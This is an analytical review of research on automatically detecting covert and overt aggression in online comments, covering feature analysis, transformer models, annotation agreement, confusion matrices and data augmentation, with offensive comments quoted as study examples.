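Suppose none of the words in a comment has any weight. The probabilities would then depend only on the constants and would roughly match the class shares in the training data. For the 2018 English data, constants of −0.32 for the non-aggressive class, −0.60 for the covert class and −1.23 for the overt class would give probabilities of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. The program would label the comment non-aggressive because that class was the largest. If the writer added the word "idiot" and it contributed 3 to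 the overt score, that score would rise to 1.77 and its probability to 0.85, changing the label to overt.

A covert attack in ordinary words therefore tends to get the default label, which depends on the training data. Only 19% of the Hindi training comments were non-aggressive, so the default would be an aggressive label, and the absence of swear words would favour covert over overt. This may be one reason Safi Samghabadi and colleagues' system overused the covert label on Hindi Facebook comments, but it can't be the only one, because the same system labelled 48% of the Hindi tweets non-aggressive.

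### Which features were useful

Safi Samghabadi and colleagues also tested each kind of feature on its own. The table shows the weighted F1 on the development data.

| Feature | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.580 | 0.616 |
| Pairs of words | 0.464 | 0.520 |
| Sequences of three words | 0.385 | 0.430 |
| Runs of four characters | 0.579 | 0.621 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.546 | not tested |
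| Counts of emotion words and self-references | 0.435 | not tested |
| Sentiment | 0.396 | not tested |
| Best combination | 0.588 | 0.627 |

Single words did almost as well as the best combination. Longer sequences did worse, probably because any particular sequence rarely recurs. This makes covert aggression harder to detect, because a phrase such as "our tax" may be hostile even though neither word is.

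Sentiment alone reached only 0.40, compared with about 0.34 for labelling the English comments at random. Such a low score makes sense if many attacks are worded positively or neutrally and many harmless comments are complaints. But the scores cover all three classes together, so they do not show how well each feature identified the covert class.

More direct evidence comes from the ten strongest features for each class in the Hindi system. Nearly all the overt features are swear words or fragments of them, including "bc" and "mc", which abbreviate two insults about incest. The covert list has no obvious swear words, but includes "?", "??", "pm" (probably the prime minister) and "ky" at the start of a word, as in the Hindi words for "what" and "why". The non-aggressive list includes "jai" (hail), "sahi" (right), "bike" and "launch". The paper's text attributes the swear words to the covert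 class, but its table lists them under the overt class, which is far more plausible.

The classifier therefore learned to treat the question mark as a cue for covert aggression. This cue fits the many rhetorical questions in the corpus, but sincere questions have question marks too.

### What word embeddings and transformers add

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, called a vector, learned from a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so a classifier trained on comments containing "moron" can treat "imbecile" as related. For English, Safi Samghabadi and colleagues used vectors trained on Google News, which covered 63% of the vocabulary in the comments, and averaged the vectors of all the words in a comment. Averaging discards word order, so the results for "she mocked him" and "he mocked her" differ only because the pronouns change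 form. Averaging also keeps "not very smart" close to "very smart".

Transformers such as BERT keep track of word order and adjust each word's vector to the words around it. In each layer, the model computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for every word. The new vector for word i is a weighted sum of all the value vectors:

new vector for word i = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + …

The weight aᵢⱼ depends on how well the query of word i matches the key of word j, and the weights for each word i add up to 1. After several layers, the vector for "smart" in "not very smart" can reflect the negation, and "tax" can have a different vector in "our tax" than in "tax return". The model has also learned a good deal of general knowledge from its initial training text.

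But the final step, from vectors to labels, still depends on the labelled data. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, examined this using three English datasets and lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. In the largest dataset, Founta, 83% of the posts with at least one listed word were offensive or abusive, compared with 8% of those without. A model trained on these posts will usually be right if it treats a post without such words as harmless. BERT strongly tended to do this on all three datasets. It also flagged some harmless posts that contained swear words, especially in the two datasets where swearing was most closely linked to the labels.

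Transformers can nevertheless find many posts that word counts miss. *MISO-BR* (Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti, 2026) compared the two approaches on 896 Brazilian Portuguese posts, half of them misogynistic. Four classifiers based on word counts had a recall of 0.50 to 0.60 on the misogynistic posts, while BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, reached 0.82. Of the 90 misogynistic posts in the test set, BERTimbau found 74 and the best word-count models found 54. BERTimbau's precision was also higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.76 or less, so its higher recall did not come from flagging posts more freely.

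The pattern would fit a model that recognises implicit misogyny, but Passos and colleagues caution that only an analysis of individual posts could confirm this. There are at least two other possible explanations:

- The word-count models learned from only 716 posts and could not know an insult that was missing from them, whereas BERTimbau had already learned from a large body of Portuguese text. Some of the additional 20 posts may therefore contain explicit but unusual insults.
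- The researchers collected many of the misogynistic posts from X with a list of search terms, while they took many of the harmless ones from an older dataset. BERTimbau may have learned to tell the two sources apart.

### What a single message leaves out

Even a model that represented every word perfectly would lack context if its only input was one comment. Without information about the speaker, it could not distinguish banter between friends from an attack by an opponent. The target might also be unclear, because comments often say only "you" or "he". The model might also lack information about recent events that the comment alludes to.

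The preceding comments can matter just as much. In the ComMA dataset, Kumar and colleagues give "You have written a great truth" as an example of a comment that abets or instigates aggression. On its own this is a compliment, but it counts as abetting because it endorses a hostile comment earlier in the thread.

One covert comment asks a student when he will finish his PhD, and for how many years he will take a scholarship out of "our tax". Readers may rely heavily on inference to recognise this as an attack.

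| Inference | Recoverable from the text? |
|---|---|
| The addressee is a doctoral student with a scholarship. | Yes. The questions presuppose it. |
| Taxpayers fund the scholarship, and the commenter identifies with them. | Yes, from "our tax". |
| The commenter thinks the PhD is taking too long. | Partly. "How many years" suggests it, but could also be a request for information. |
| The commenter does not want an answer. | Partly. The reference to tax makes a sincere question unlikely. |
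| The comment portrays the student as a freeloader. | Partly. A reader needs to know the common complaint about students who live at public expense. |
| The student is a particular person known for something else. | No. The comment does not name him. |
| The commenter's real objection is to what that person has said or done. | No. This depends on the video, the thread or the news. |

Several other examples in the dataset mock a man named Kanhaiya, apparently Kanhaiya Kumar, a doctoral student and student leader whom Delhi police arrested for sedition in 2016. The PhD comment may be about him too. If so, the complaint about the scholarship is a way of attacking him for his politics, and a reader who has never heard of him will miss this part of the attack.

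The only strong sign of hostility is "our tax". Without it, the comment would be a question any aunt might ask. A word-count classifier would probably give "tax" little weight, because the word also occurs in harmless comments about budgets and prices. The Hindi system might still label the comment covert because of its two question marks, but it could mislabel the aunt's question for the same reason. A transformer could connect "our tax" with the scholarship, and its training data may include similar complaints, so it has a better chance of getting the label right for a good reason. It still could not identify the student from the comment alone.

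### The main forms of covert attack

*Implicitly Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) divides abuse without clearly abusive words into subtypes, including sarcasm, rhetorical questions, stereotypes, euphemisms and dehumanising metaphors. Insincere politeness and insinuation are not separate subtypes in this scheme, but insincere politeness is central to the definition of covert aggression, and insinuation is common in the examples. Each form removes a different cue that a classifier could use or adds a misleading one.

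Sarcasm misleads classifiers with positive wording. Wiegand and colleagues cite the comment "It's always fun watching sports with a woman in the room." The word "fun" suggests approval, and nothing in the sentence contradicts it. To understand the insult, a reader has to know the prejudice that women don't understand sports and guess that the writer shares it. Similarly, only someone who knows the contestant's answer would recognise the insult in Waseem and colleagues' beauty-pageant example.

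In a Turkish test set, transformers missed hate speech much more often when it was sarcastic. For *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) collected 479 entries from the discussion site Ekşi Sözlük and labelled each for hate speech and sarcasm. They trained two transformers on each of two existing hate-speech datasets and tested the four resulting classifiers on the new entries. Recall was 0.66 to 0.82 on hateful entries without sarcasm and 0.29 to 0.40 on sarcastic ones. All four classifiers missed the same 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries, many of which used mock praise or implied a threat. One sarcastic entry in the test set, about Syrians on an Istanbul beach, calls them "our brothers" and asks whether they shouldn't enjoy the beach a little after a tiring war.

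The classifiers also received the discussion's title, which often named the topic and hinted at the hostility, but this context was not enough. However, the sarcastic entries may differ from the others in ways other than sarcasm, and Metin and Keküllüoğlu leave open whether the classifiers failed to interpret the wording or lacked background knowledge.

Sarcasm can also lead a classifier to flag harmless posts. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, trained several models on MetaHate, a collection of 36 datasets with 1.2 million posts. The best model, ELECTRA, wrongly flagged 8,215 harmless test posts as hateful and missed 3,393 hateful ones. The researchers examined some of these errors. The wrongly flagged posts included exaggerated threats made as jokes and sarcasm, such as exaggerated praise and remarks that mocked stereotypes.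 The missed posts included aggressive ones with no direct signs of hate.

Chapagain and colleagues do not say how many errors of each type there were, so it is unclear how many of the 8,215 false alarms were caused by sarcasm. They also gave the smaller, hateful class extra weight in training, which tends to produce more false alarms of every kind. The examples do show that a classifier cannot solve the problem by treating sarcasm as a sign of hostility, because some sarcastic posts make fun of other people's prejudice.

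A rhetorical question makes a statement in the form of a question, and its wording doesn't show whether the writer wants an answer. Another example from Wiegand and colleagues, "Did Stevie Wonder choose these 'models'?", insults the models' looks, but readers need to know that Stevie Wonder is blind to recognize the insult. The quotation marks around "models" are a hint, though writers also use them for ordinary quotations.

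Other rhetorical questions attack through an assumption. *Latent Hatred* (2021), a study of implicit hate speech, includes one asking whether someone can tell Black people in Chicago to stop killing each other before the city becomes Detroit. The question assumes that Black residents in general are responsible for the killing. A classifier could treat the combination of a racial group and the word "killing" as a warning sign, but a sincere question about the victims of violence might contain the same words.

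Polite words such as "please", "thank you" and "congratulations" mislead when the writer does not mean them. *The Mask of Civility* (2026), a study of mock politeness in Chinese, distinguishes a mismatch within the text from a mismatch between the text and its context. The first kind leaves evidence in the text that a classifier can use. In one of Wiegand and colleagues' examples, the writer thanks someone for their "fortitude and perseverance" and then asks them to give the politician Mitch McConnell "a kick in the butt".

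With the second kind, the text may be polite throughout. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene from a Chinese television drama in which a consort warmly congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within days. Everyone at court knows that the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the congratulation raises doubts about who the father is. The empress understands this, but a less astute consort takes the words as sincere praise. A classifier given only the sentence has less information than either of these listeners.

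Sometimes a classifier misses a criticism because it doesn't know the speaker's private opinion. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested a language model on feedback about performances such as recitals. The model recognised all 31 blunt criticisms but only one of the 14 that were hinted at. The annotators knew how the speakers had privately rated the performances, but the model did not. They could tell that "It was interesting" was a criticism because the speaker had given the performance 0 out of 3. Without that rating, the remark could be mild praise.

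Translation can also hide such cues. The ComMA comment that tells an overeducated "son" to return home uses the Hindi phrase "ghar waapsi", which is also the name of Hindu nationalist campaigns to convert Muslims and Christians to Hinduism. The comment may well allude to those campaigns, but the English version is merely condescending.

An insinuation leaves the accusation unstated, so the reader has to supply it. Wiegand and colleagues place "She still thinks she matters" in a residual category; the word "still" implies that she does not matter. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of hate speech in Bangla, lists "Nowadays everyone is a leader" among its implicit examples. Depending on the context, this could be contempt for upstart politicians or a remark about a new style of management. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* notes that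 people can easily dismiss or overlook implicit abuse. Insinuation makes this especially easy because the writer can always claim to have meant only the literal words.

Stereotypes need not contain negative words either. "Jews are good at making money", one of Wiegand and colleagues' examples, is positive in tone but repeats an antisemitic cliché. Saying the same about women would not be abusive, but telling them they belong in the kitchen would be. A classifier therefore has to link each stereotype to the group it targets. Some grammatical clues may help, such as "always" in general statements or "the Jew" used for a whole group. Posts that portray a group as criminals are easier to recognise because they usually contain verbs such as "steal" or "rape".

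Even a familiar stereotype doesn't show that a post is aggressive, since people also repeat such claims to reject them. Wiegand and colleagues examined 50 tweets containing the clause "homosexuality is unnatural" and found that in 76% of them the writer was reporting the claim and clearly opposed it.

Euphemisms replace a hostile expression with a milder one. In "I'm not excited about your existence", the writer negates a positive word instead of saying "I hate you". A word-count model can assign weights to "not" and "excited", but its training data may not have included the combination. A transformer can usually handle the negation, though it must still recognise the remark as an understatement.

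Other euphemisms depend on cultural knowledge. One tweet in *ParsHate*, a dataset of 10,000 Persian tweets (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), asks "British-bred mullahs" what colour rope they would like. It sounds like an offer of choice but is a call to hang them. A language model trained on the dataset labelled the tweet non-hateful. The model's F1 was about 84% on explicit hate but in single digits on implicit hate, where it had the most trouble with cultural and historical references. Only 7% of the hateful tweets were implicit, so the model had few examples to learn from.

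Metaphors can dehumanise people without naming an animal or a disease. Wiegand and colleagues give examples in which Muslims "waddle" around the streets and gay people "mushroom out of the ground". Neither verb is abusive in itself, since toddlers waddle and new cafés mushroom. Recognising the abuse requires knowing that these verbs normally describe animals, plants or things, and that the writer chose them to make a group of people seem less than human. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that researchers compile lists of such verbs, but a list would also match harmless uses unless the classifier checked the verb's subject. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that classifiers frequently misclassify dehumanising sentences in Bangla that contain no profanity.

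### How common these forms are in the TRAC data

Wiegand and colleagues examined five English datasets to find out how often each subtype occurs. One was the TRAC 2018 training and development data, which contains 15,000 comments. In that dataset, 67% of the aggressive comments contained no word from the researchers' list of abusive words. The researchers sorted a random sample of 500 of these comments into categories.

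| Category | Share of the TRAC sample |
|---|---|
| Group portrayed as criminals or wrongdoers | 18.2% |
| Other stereotype | 13.4% |
| Call for action, such as a punishment | 3.8% |
| Dehumanisation | 2.2% |
| Euphemism | 1.4% |
| Rhetorical question | 1.2% |
| Sarcasm | 1.0% |
| Abusive comparison | 0.6% |
| Other implicit abuse that requires world knowledge | 9.8% |
| Explicit abuse that the word list had missed | 11.4% |
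| Unknown | 37.0% |

About 60% of all aggressive comments had no abusive words, after correcting for explicit abuse that the list had missed. In the same data, 61% of aggressive comments were covert. The two groups probably overlap a great deal but are not identical, because a comment can be overtly aggressive without containing an abusive word.

Sarcasm and rhetorical questions are surprisingly rare in the sample, given their prominence in descriptions of covert aggression. One reason may be that each comment counts only once, so a rhetorical question that accuses a group of a crime could be counted in the first row instead. Sarcastic comments may also be among the 37% that Wiegand and colleagues could not classify. Some of these were as short as "RIP" or "Ouch!", and the researchers report that a large part of the unclassified comments would make sense only with more context, such as a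 link or a picture.

Wiegand and colleagues expect that, with suitable training data, classifiers could learn to detect stereotypes, calls for action, dehumanisation, euphemisms and comparisons to some extent. These categories account for about 40% of the sample, while sarcasm, rhetorical questions and the other cases that require world knowledge account for only 12%. In more than a third of the comments, people who set out to identify the attack could not say what form it took, so the lack of context may be a bigger obstacle than sarcasm in this corpus.

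## How much of the difficulty comes from the labels and the three-class design?

The labels and the three-class design both contribute, but neither explains the whole gap in detection between covert and overt aggression. Annotators agreed only moderately in trials for the 2018 corpus, which limits the score any classifier can reach. The three-class design adds errors because covert aggression lies between overt aggression and non-aggression, so a classifier can mistake it for either. In the confusion matrices of the three main TRAC 2018 teams, 11% to 79% of the errors on covert posts come from labeling them as overt.

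### How annotators labelled the 2018 corpus

Kumar and colleagues first tried out their labels with four annotators and about 500 items. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of labels on the same item that differ. Dₑ is the expected disagreement, the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. Alpha is 1 if the annotators always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than by chance.

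With only three labels, annotators will often agree by chance. The English training data are 42% non-aggressive, 35% covert and 23% overt. Two labels drawn at random from that mix would match 35% of the time (0.42² + 0.35² + 0.23²), so Dₑ would be 0.65.

For the three main labels, alpha was 0.49. With the English class mix, two annotators would disagree on about 33% of items (0.51 × 0.65). Kumar and colleagues call the result below par, even for something as open to interpretation as aggression. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended requiring an alpha of at least 0.80 for reliable data and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80.

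Kumar and colleagues then defined the categories more strictly and ran a second trial on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower. In this trial, 77 people made 10 to 135 judgments each, and three people labelled each of about 1,100 items. Agreement was slightly above 72% for the three main labels and about 57% for the ten effects, such as physical threat or political aggression. Kumar and colleagues considered this significantly higher than in the first trial and went ahead with the full corpus.

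The 72% is a raw percentage, so it can't be compared directly with the alpha of 0.49, which is corrected for chance agreement. The paper does not explain how the percentage was calculated. If it is the share of label pairs that matched, alpha would be about 0.57 in the English class mix, a modest improvement on 0.49. If it is the average share of the three annotators who chose an item's most popular label, pairs of annotators agreed only 44% to 58% of the time, and alpha was at most about 0.35, lower than in the first trial.

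Neither figure describes the final labels. Four doctoral students in linguistics, all native speakers of Hindi with near-native English, labelled the whole corpus. They may well have been more consistent than a crowd of 77, but Kumar and colleagues report neither an agreement figure for this stage nor how many of the four labelled each comment.

### The best score a classifier could reach

Disagreement between annotators limits how well a classifier can score because the organisers compared predictions with these labels. If two careful readers would label a comment differently, a classifier cannot reliably predict which reader's label ended up in the test set.

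How low the limit is depends on how the disagreement is spread. Suppose that one person labelled each comment and that any two annotators would agree 67% of the time. Two extreme cases fit that figure:

- A third of the comments are clear, and the rest split annotators evenly between two labels. The best possible classifier gets the clear comments right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 67%.
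- Every comment is slightly doubtful. About 81% of annotators would choose the same label for it, and the others would divide evenly between the remaining two. A classifier that always predicted the favoured label would have an accuracy of 81%.

The limit would therefore be between 67% and 81%. Safi Samghabadi and colleagues had the highest accuracy in the three main teams' matrices, 65% on Hindi Facebook, and the winning system on English Facebook had 62%. These systems may have been close to the limit or well below it. The calculation is rough, because the trial items may have been easier or harder than the test comments and the doctoral students may have agreed more often.

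The limit for the covert class alone could be lower, since annotators have to guess whether a polite phrase is sincere. Kumar and colleagues do not break agreement down by class, so this cannot be confirmed from their figures. Labelling errors would make covert comments look harder to detect than overt ones only if they affected the covert label in particular. If annotators gave one comment in ten a wrong label at random, in a test set with the class mix of English Facebook, even a perfect classifier would appear to find only 77% of the covert comments and 77% of the overt ones, compared with 98% of the non-aggressive ones. The two aggressive classes would be affected equally because both are small and would receive the same number of mislabelled non-aggressive comments.

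### Doubtful labels

Several teams that examined the data found labels that are hard to defend. Safi Samghabadi and colleagues blame some of their classifier's mistakes on how subjective aggression levels are, and give examples from the development data. In one, the writer wants the politician Sitaram Yechuri to shut his "bloody piehole" and threatens to defecate in his mouth. The annotators labelled this covert, so the classifier's label of overt counts as a level error, even though it fits the definitions much better.

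A Hindi comment in the same list calls its target a "chutya", a vulgar word for a fool, and asks whether he took a course in it or was born that way. It is also labeled covert, perhaps because it is a rhetorical question. But a different spelling of the word is among the ten strongest features for overt aggression in the Hindi system, so the annotators must usually have treated the word as overt. Another comment in the list is labeled overt even though it contains no swear words. It accuses a Bollywood figure of preparing for politics because his career is almost over.

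The 2020 data have similar problems. *Bagging BERT Models for Robust Aggression Identification*, Risch and Krestel's paper on the TRAC 2020 competition, includes a few sample training comments. A call to kill all women who file false rape and dowry cases is labeled covert, while "I think feminists are lesbians" is labeled overt. The definitions suggest the reverse, because the first is a command to kill and the second is a plain statement with no swear word. An annotator might have read the call to kill as exaggeration, but the project's later guidelines list commands among the marks of overt aggression.

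Other doubtful labels involve the non-aggressive class. *Hater-O-Genius Aggression Classification using Capsule Networks* cites a comment saying that Pakistan produces only one thing, "terrorists", and that the addressee will soon feel the touch of this product in his own province. The comment is labelled non-aggressive, although its trade metaphor makes it a good example of a covert attack. A classifier that labelled it covert would have lost precision on that class. The same paper found "#salute you my friend" labelled overt. The salute may be sarcastic, but that would make the comment covert. The researchers kept such labels so that they could compare their results fairly with earlier ones.

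Kumar and colleagues, who organised the 2018 competition, report that most participants considered the data high quality but that some pointed out labels that seemed wrong. They agree that some labels looked "highly implausible" and conclude that several people should validate the annotations. A very small part of the English data was also in mixed Hindi and English or in other languages, such as German.

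None of these papers estimates how many labels are wrong. They give only examples that someone found odd, often after a classifier had disagreed with the label, so the error rate can't be estimated from them. But the examples show that annotators, not classifiers, made some of the errors in the confusion matrices, and that annotators did not separate overt from covert aggression consistently.

### How later projects changed the procedure

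For the 2020 data, Bhattacharya and colleagues gave all annotators the same sample file and found that they agreed unanimously in about 75% of cases or more. The team settled the other cases by testing counterexamples, consulting outside native speakers and, if necessary, voting. Annotators could also flag doubtful comments for discussion. The researchers note in the guidelines for the misogyny labels that missing context often made it unclear whether a comment was sarcastic. Voting gives such a comment a single label but doesn't make the sarcasm easier for a classifier to recognise.

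The ComMA project made larger changes. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the 2018 scheme had too many tags for annotators to apply precisely and that it put overlapping categories, such as cursing and non-threatening aggression, on the same level. The new scheme separates intensity from form and adds two conversational roles: counterspeech, which answers hostile speech without aggression, and gaslighting, which plays down or distorts someone's painful experience. Annotators could also use a temporary "unclear" label, which the team had to replace by discussion or majority vote before releasing the data.

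Annotators also saw more context. According to the 2022 published version of the paper, Kumar and colleagues gave them the complete thread in its original order for YouTube and Telegram comments, but not for tweets. At least two people, and usually three, labelled each comment. The annotators regularly discussed what the commenters were doing, but not which label to choose.

The researchers measured alpha before and after they revised the guidelines. The table appears to show the second-phase figures for the aggression label.

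| Language | Alpha, first phase | Annotators and comments | Alpha, second phase | Annotators and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meitei | 0.28 | 5 and 140 | 0.51 | 3 and 205 |
| Bangla | 0.41 | 2 and 275 | 0.66 | 3 and 208 |
| Hindi | 0.42 | 3 and 230 | 0.93 | 2 and 209 |

Agreement rose in all three languages, most in Hindi. The causes are hard to separate because the second phase followed both discussions among the annotators and changes to the tags and guidelines, and the number of annotators changed too. The Hindi figure comes from only two people, who may have developed habits that other readers would not share.

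Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator's politics and social position affect the labels, and publish a short profile of each annotator. All four annotators of the Hindi and English data were Hindu men between 25 and 32. The researchers had looked for videos and channels whose comments attacked women and religious minorities, especially Muslims. Even if these four annotators agreed closely, the people targeted by the comments might draw the line between covert and non-aggressive in a different place.

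Better agreement did not make the task easy for a simple classifier either. Kumar and colleagues trained one on sequences of words and characters. Its micro-F1 for aggression, which equals accuracy when every comment has exactly one label, was 0.47 in Meitei, 0.40 in Bangla and 0.56 in Hindi. Labelling every Bangla comment overt would have scored 0.48. One reason may be that the class mix changed, since covert comments made up 15% of the Bangla training data but 25% of the test data. Another may be that some labels depended on a thread that the classifier was not given.

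### Why a middle class loses items on both sides

Even with perfect labels, a class between two others is harder to identify. Risch and Krestel's 2020 system often confused covert comments with both other classes. They found this unsurprising because non-aggressive and overt comments each resemble covert ones more than they resemble each other.

In a small model that illustrates the effect, non-aggressive posts sit at −1 on a scale, covert posts at 0 and overt posts at 1, and the classes are equally common. The classifier receives only the sum of each post's position and random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. It labels anything below −0.5 non-aggressive, anything above 0.5 overt and the rest covert.

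An overt post has a 69% chance of being labelled correctly, because it is mislabelled only if noise pushes it down by more than 0.5. A non-aggressive post has the same chance, because it is mislabelled only if noise pushes it up by more than 0.5. A covert post has a boundary on each side, so the same amount of noise can mislabel it in either direction, and its chance of being labelled correctly is 38%.

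The table compares the model with two systems from 2018 on English tweets, where the three classes were roughly similar in size. Each cell gives the percentages labelled overt, covert and non-aggressive, and some cells do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| True class | Model | Risch and Krestel | Safi Samghabadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAG | 69 / 24 / 7 | 64 / 25 / 11 | 68 / 20 / 12 |
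| CAG | 31 / 38 / 31 | 33 / 38 / 30 | 36 / 32 / 32 |
| NAG | 7 / 24 / 69 | 2 / 19 / 79 | 5 / 22 / 73 |

The match is surprisingly close for a model with invented positions and noise, but it does not prove that the classifiers worked this way. The scale is better understood as the amount of visible hostility, which is roughly what a classifier that relies on hostile words would measure. It cannot represent severity, because Kumar and colleagues state that overt and covert aggression differ purely in the kind of language.

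The model fits the English Facebook data much less well. In the model, covert posts are more than four times as likely as non-aggressive ones to receive the overt label (31% against 7%). In Risch and Krestel's 2018 confusion matrix, the rates are 14% and 10%, the same as for the winning system. Non-aggressive comments were therefore nearly as likely as covert attacks to be labelled overt, which would make sense if some of them contained banter or swear words. A single scale cannot represent a post that looks very hostile but is not aggressive.

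The Hindi Facebook results are harder for the model to explain, because covert recall was the highest of the three classes. The model can produce this pattern if the classifier uses the covert label more freely. With boundaries at −1 and 1, recall is 68% for the middle class and 50% for each outer class. Risch and Krestel's system had recall of 82% for covert, 52% for overt and 48% for non-aggressive comments. Recall for the outer classes is close to the model's, but the system found more of the covert comments than the model predicts. It also labelled 11% of the non-aggressive comments overt, compared with 2% in the model. A class in the middle therefore need not have low recall, and its position does not fully explain the Hindi results.

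Safi Samghabadi and colleagues offer another explanation for the results on Hindi Facebook comments. Their system relied on words and often labelled overt comments covert. They infer that even indirect attacks in Hindi contain many swear words. If they are right, the annotators did not separate the classes by wording as the definitions required, and part of the apparent difficulty with the covert class comes from the labels.

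The matrices give a rough estimate of how many errors the three-way design adds. If systems had only needed to separate aggressive from non-aggressive posts, level errors, which confuse covert with overt aggression, would not have counted. The next table shows their share of each system's errors on covert posts. Aroyehun and Gelbukh did not enter the Hindi tracks.

| Test set | Aroyehun and Gelbukh | Risch and Krestel | Safi Samghabadi and colleagues |
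|---|---|---|---|
| English Facebook | 26% | 38% | 44% |
| English Twitter | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Hindi Facebook | no entry | 79% | 69% |
| Hindi Twitter | no entry | 11% | 22% |

On English Twitter, more than half of the errors on covert posts came from confusing covert with overt aggression. On Hindi Twitter, most would still have been errors in a two-class task that separated only aggressive from non-aggressive posts. These shares are approximate because a classifier trained on two classes would make somewhat different predictions.

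Merging the classes would not make covert posts as easy to detect as overt ones either. In the model, the classifier labels 31% of covert posts non-aggressive but only 7% of overt ones, and both figures would stay the same if the two aggressive labels became one. The difference arises because the language of covert posts is closer to that of harmless posts, so it does not depend on the number of labels. Merging would also hide this difference from anyone reading the scores. Kumar and colleagues kept the two labels in ComMA partly because a two-way task would reveal less about how classifiers perform.

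### Does class size explain the gap?

Rarity cannot explain why classifiers did worse on covert than on overt aggression in the 2018 English data. Classifiers often do worst on the class with the fewest training examples, but here that was the overt class. *Hater-O-Genius Aggression Classification using Capsule Networks* reports that its system did better on the overt class even though it was trained on an enlarged version of the data with 14,187 covert and 9,137 overt comments. The researchers attribute this to overt aggression being explicit.

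The English matrices for the 2018 test sets also show a lower F1 for covert aggression, even where covert recall was higher than overt recall. In those cases, the larger number of covert examples probably raised recall by making the classifiers more likely to assign the covert label.

The Hindi training data contain almost equal numbers of covert and overt comments, which makes them close to a controlled comparison. Safi Samghabadi and colleagues suggest that this balance may be why word-based features worked better in Hindi than in English. The balance cannot explain why the same classifiers found a much larger share of the covert Facebook comments than of the overt ones. The small size of the non-aggressive class in Hindi may matter more, but it cannot explain the many misses on Hindi tweets.

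Covert examples were scarce in the 2020 English training set, which had 453 covert, 435 overt and 3,375 non-aggressive comments. Risch and Krestel gave the rare classes extra weight in training, and their system had the best result on the English test set, with a weighted F1 of 0.80. Its results for the covert and overt classes still differed considerably, although the two were about equally scarce.

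| Class | Recall | Precision | F1 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAG | 66% | 77% | 0.71 | 7% |
| CAG | 71% | 54% | 0.61 | 16% |

The precision and F1 figures are calculated from the published percentages and class sizes. In 2020, covert recall was higher than overt recall and higher than in any of the 2018 English matrices, even though the system trained on about a tenth as many covert examples as in 2018. The two years are not directly comparable, because the 2020 system also used a much stronger language model and classified different comments. But covert comments again had a lower F1 than overt ones and were more than twice as likely to be labelled non-aggressive. A shortage of examples may have reduced performance on both aggressive classes in 2020, but it cannot explain the difference between them.

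The Meitei part of ComMA could be used to test whether the covert class is still the hardest when it is also the largest, since it makes up 1,495 of the 3,209 training comments there. But Kumar and colleagues report only a single score for all three aggression labels in Meitei, so the answer is unknown.

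## Do more data, reweighting and pre-trained models raise covert recall?

These methods can raise covert recall, but the evidence is thin. In TRAC 2020, an ensemble of 20 BERT models found 71% of the covert English comments, compared with 54% for another team's single BERT model, and raised only slightly more false alarms. Nobody tested which part of the ensemble system caused the improvement. The other methods raised overall scores by varying amounts, but their developers rarely reported results for the covert class.

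### Back-translation

Back-translation enlarges a training set by translating each comment into another language and back, then giving the reworded copy the original label. Aroyehun and Gelbukh did this through French, Spanish, German and Hindi, which made their English training set five times as large.

They compared a linear classifier, which adds up learned weights for runs of characters, with seven neural networks built from three components. A CNN detects patterns in short windows of words. An LSTM processes the comment word by word and keeps a running memory, and a BiLSTM does so in both directions. The table shows the weighted F1 on the 2018 English development data. The last column shows the scores with pseudo-labelling added, which is explained below.

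| Classifier | Original data | With back-translation | With pseudo-labels too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.512 | 0.514 | not tested |
| CNN | 0.499 | 0.552 | 0.574 |
| LSTM | 0.494 | 0.568 | 0.556 |
| BiLSTM | 0.471 | 0.527 | 0.578 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.470 | 0.530 | 0.582 |
| LSTM-CNN | 0.368 | 0.562 | 0.573 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.384 | 0.527 | 0.557 |
| BiLSTM-CNN | 0.484 | 0.552 | 0.544 |

Every network did worse than the linear classifier on the original data and better with back-translation. The LSTM gained 0.074. The paper's text gives its gain as 0.143, but in the table that is the CNN-BiLSTM's gain. The linear classifier gained almost nothing, which suggests that back-translation helped mainly by supplying the extra examples the networks needed.

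Risch and Krestel gained much less in 2018. They translated 15,000 comments into French, German and Spanish and back, which gave them 60,000. In ten-fold cross-validation, their neural network's F1 rose from 0.572 to 0.585, and their full ensemble's rose from 0.606 to 0.608. Even without the extra data, their network did better than any of Aroyehun and Gelbukh's, so it may have had less room to improve.

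Neither team reported covert recall with and without the back-translated copies, so the improvement could have come from any of the three classes. Both teams trained on back-translated data, but their systems found 45% and 63% of the covert comments in the Facebook test set, so other differences between the systems evidently mattered a great deal.

### Does a reworded copy keep its sarcasm?

Researchers who use back-translation assume that a copy deserves the same label as the original. This is fairly safe for an overt insult. Risch and Krestel's example "AAP dont need the monsters like u", about an Indian political party, becomes "AAP does not need monsters like you" after translation into French and back, which is just as hostile.

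Their other example is a Diwali greeting that wishes the Indian economy health, wealth and growth. The copy translated through Spanish mentions health twice and no longer mentions India. The copies translated through French and German also lose the double exclamation mark after "Diwali". These changes matter little in a sincere greeting, but a sarcastic writer may rely on an odd word or excessive punctuation to show that the praise is false. If translation removes these cues, the copy is an ordinary compliment labelled covertly aggressive, and training on it may make the classifier more likely to mislabel sincere compliments.

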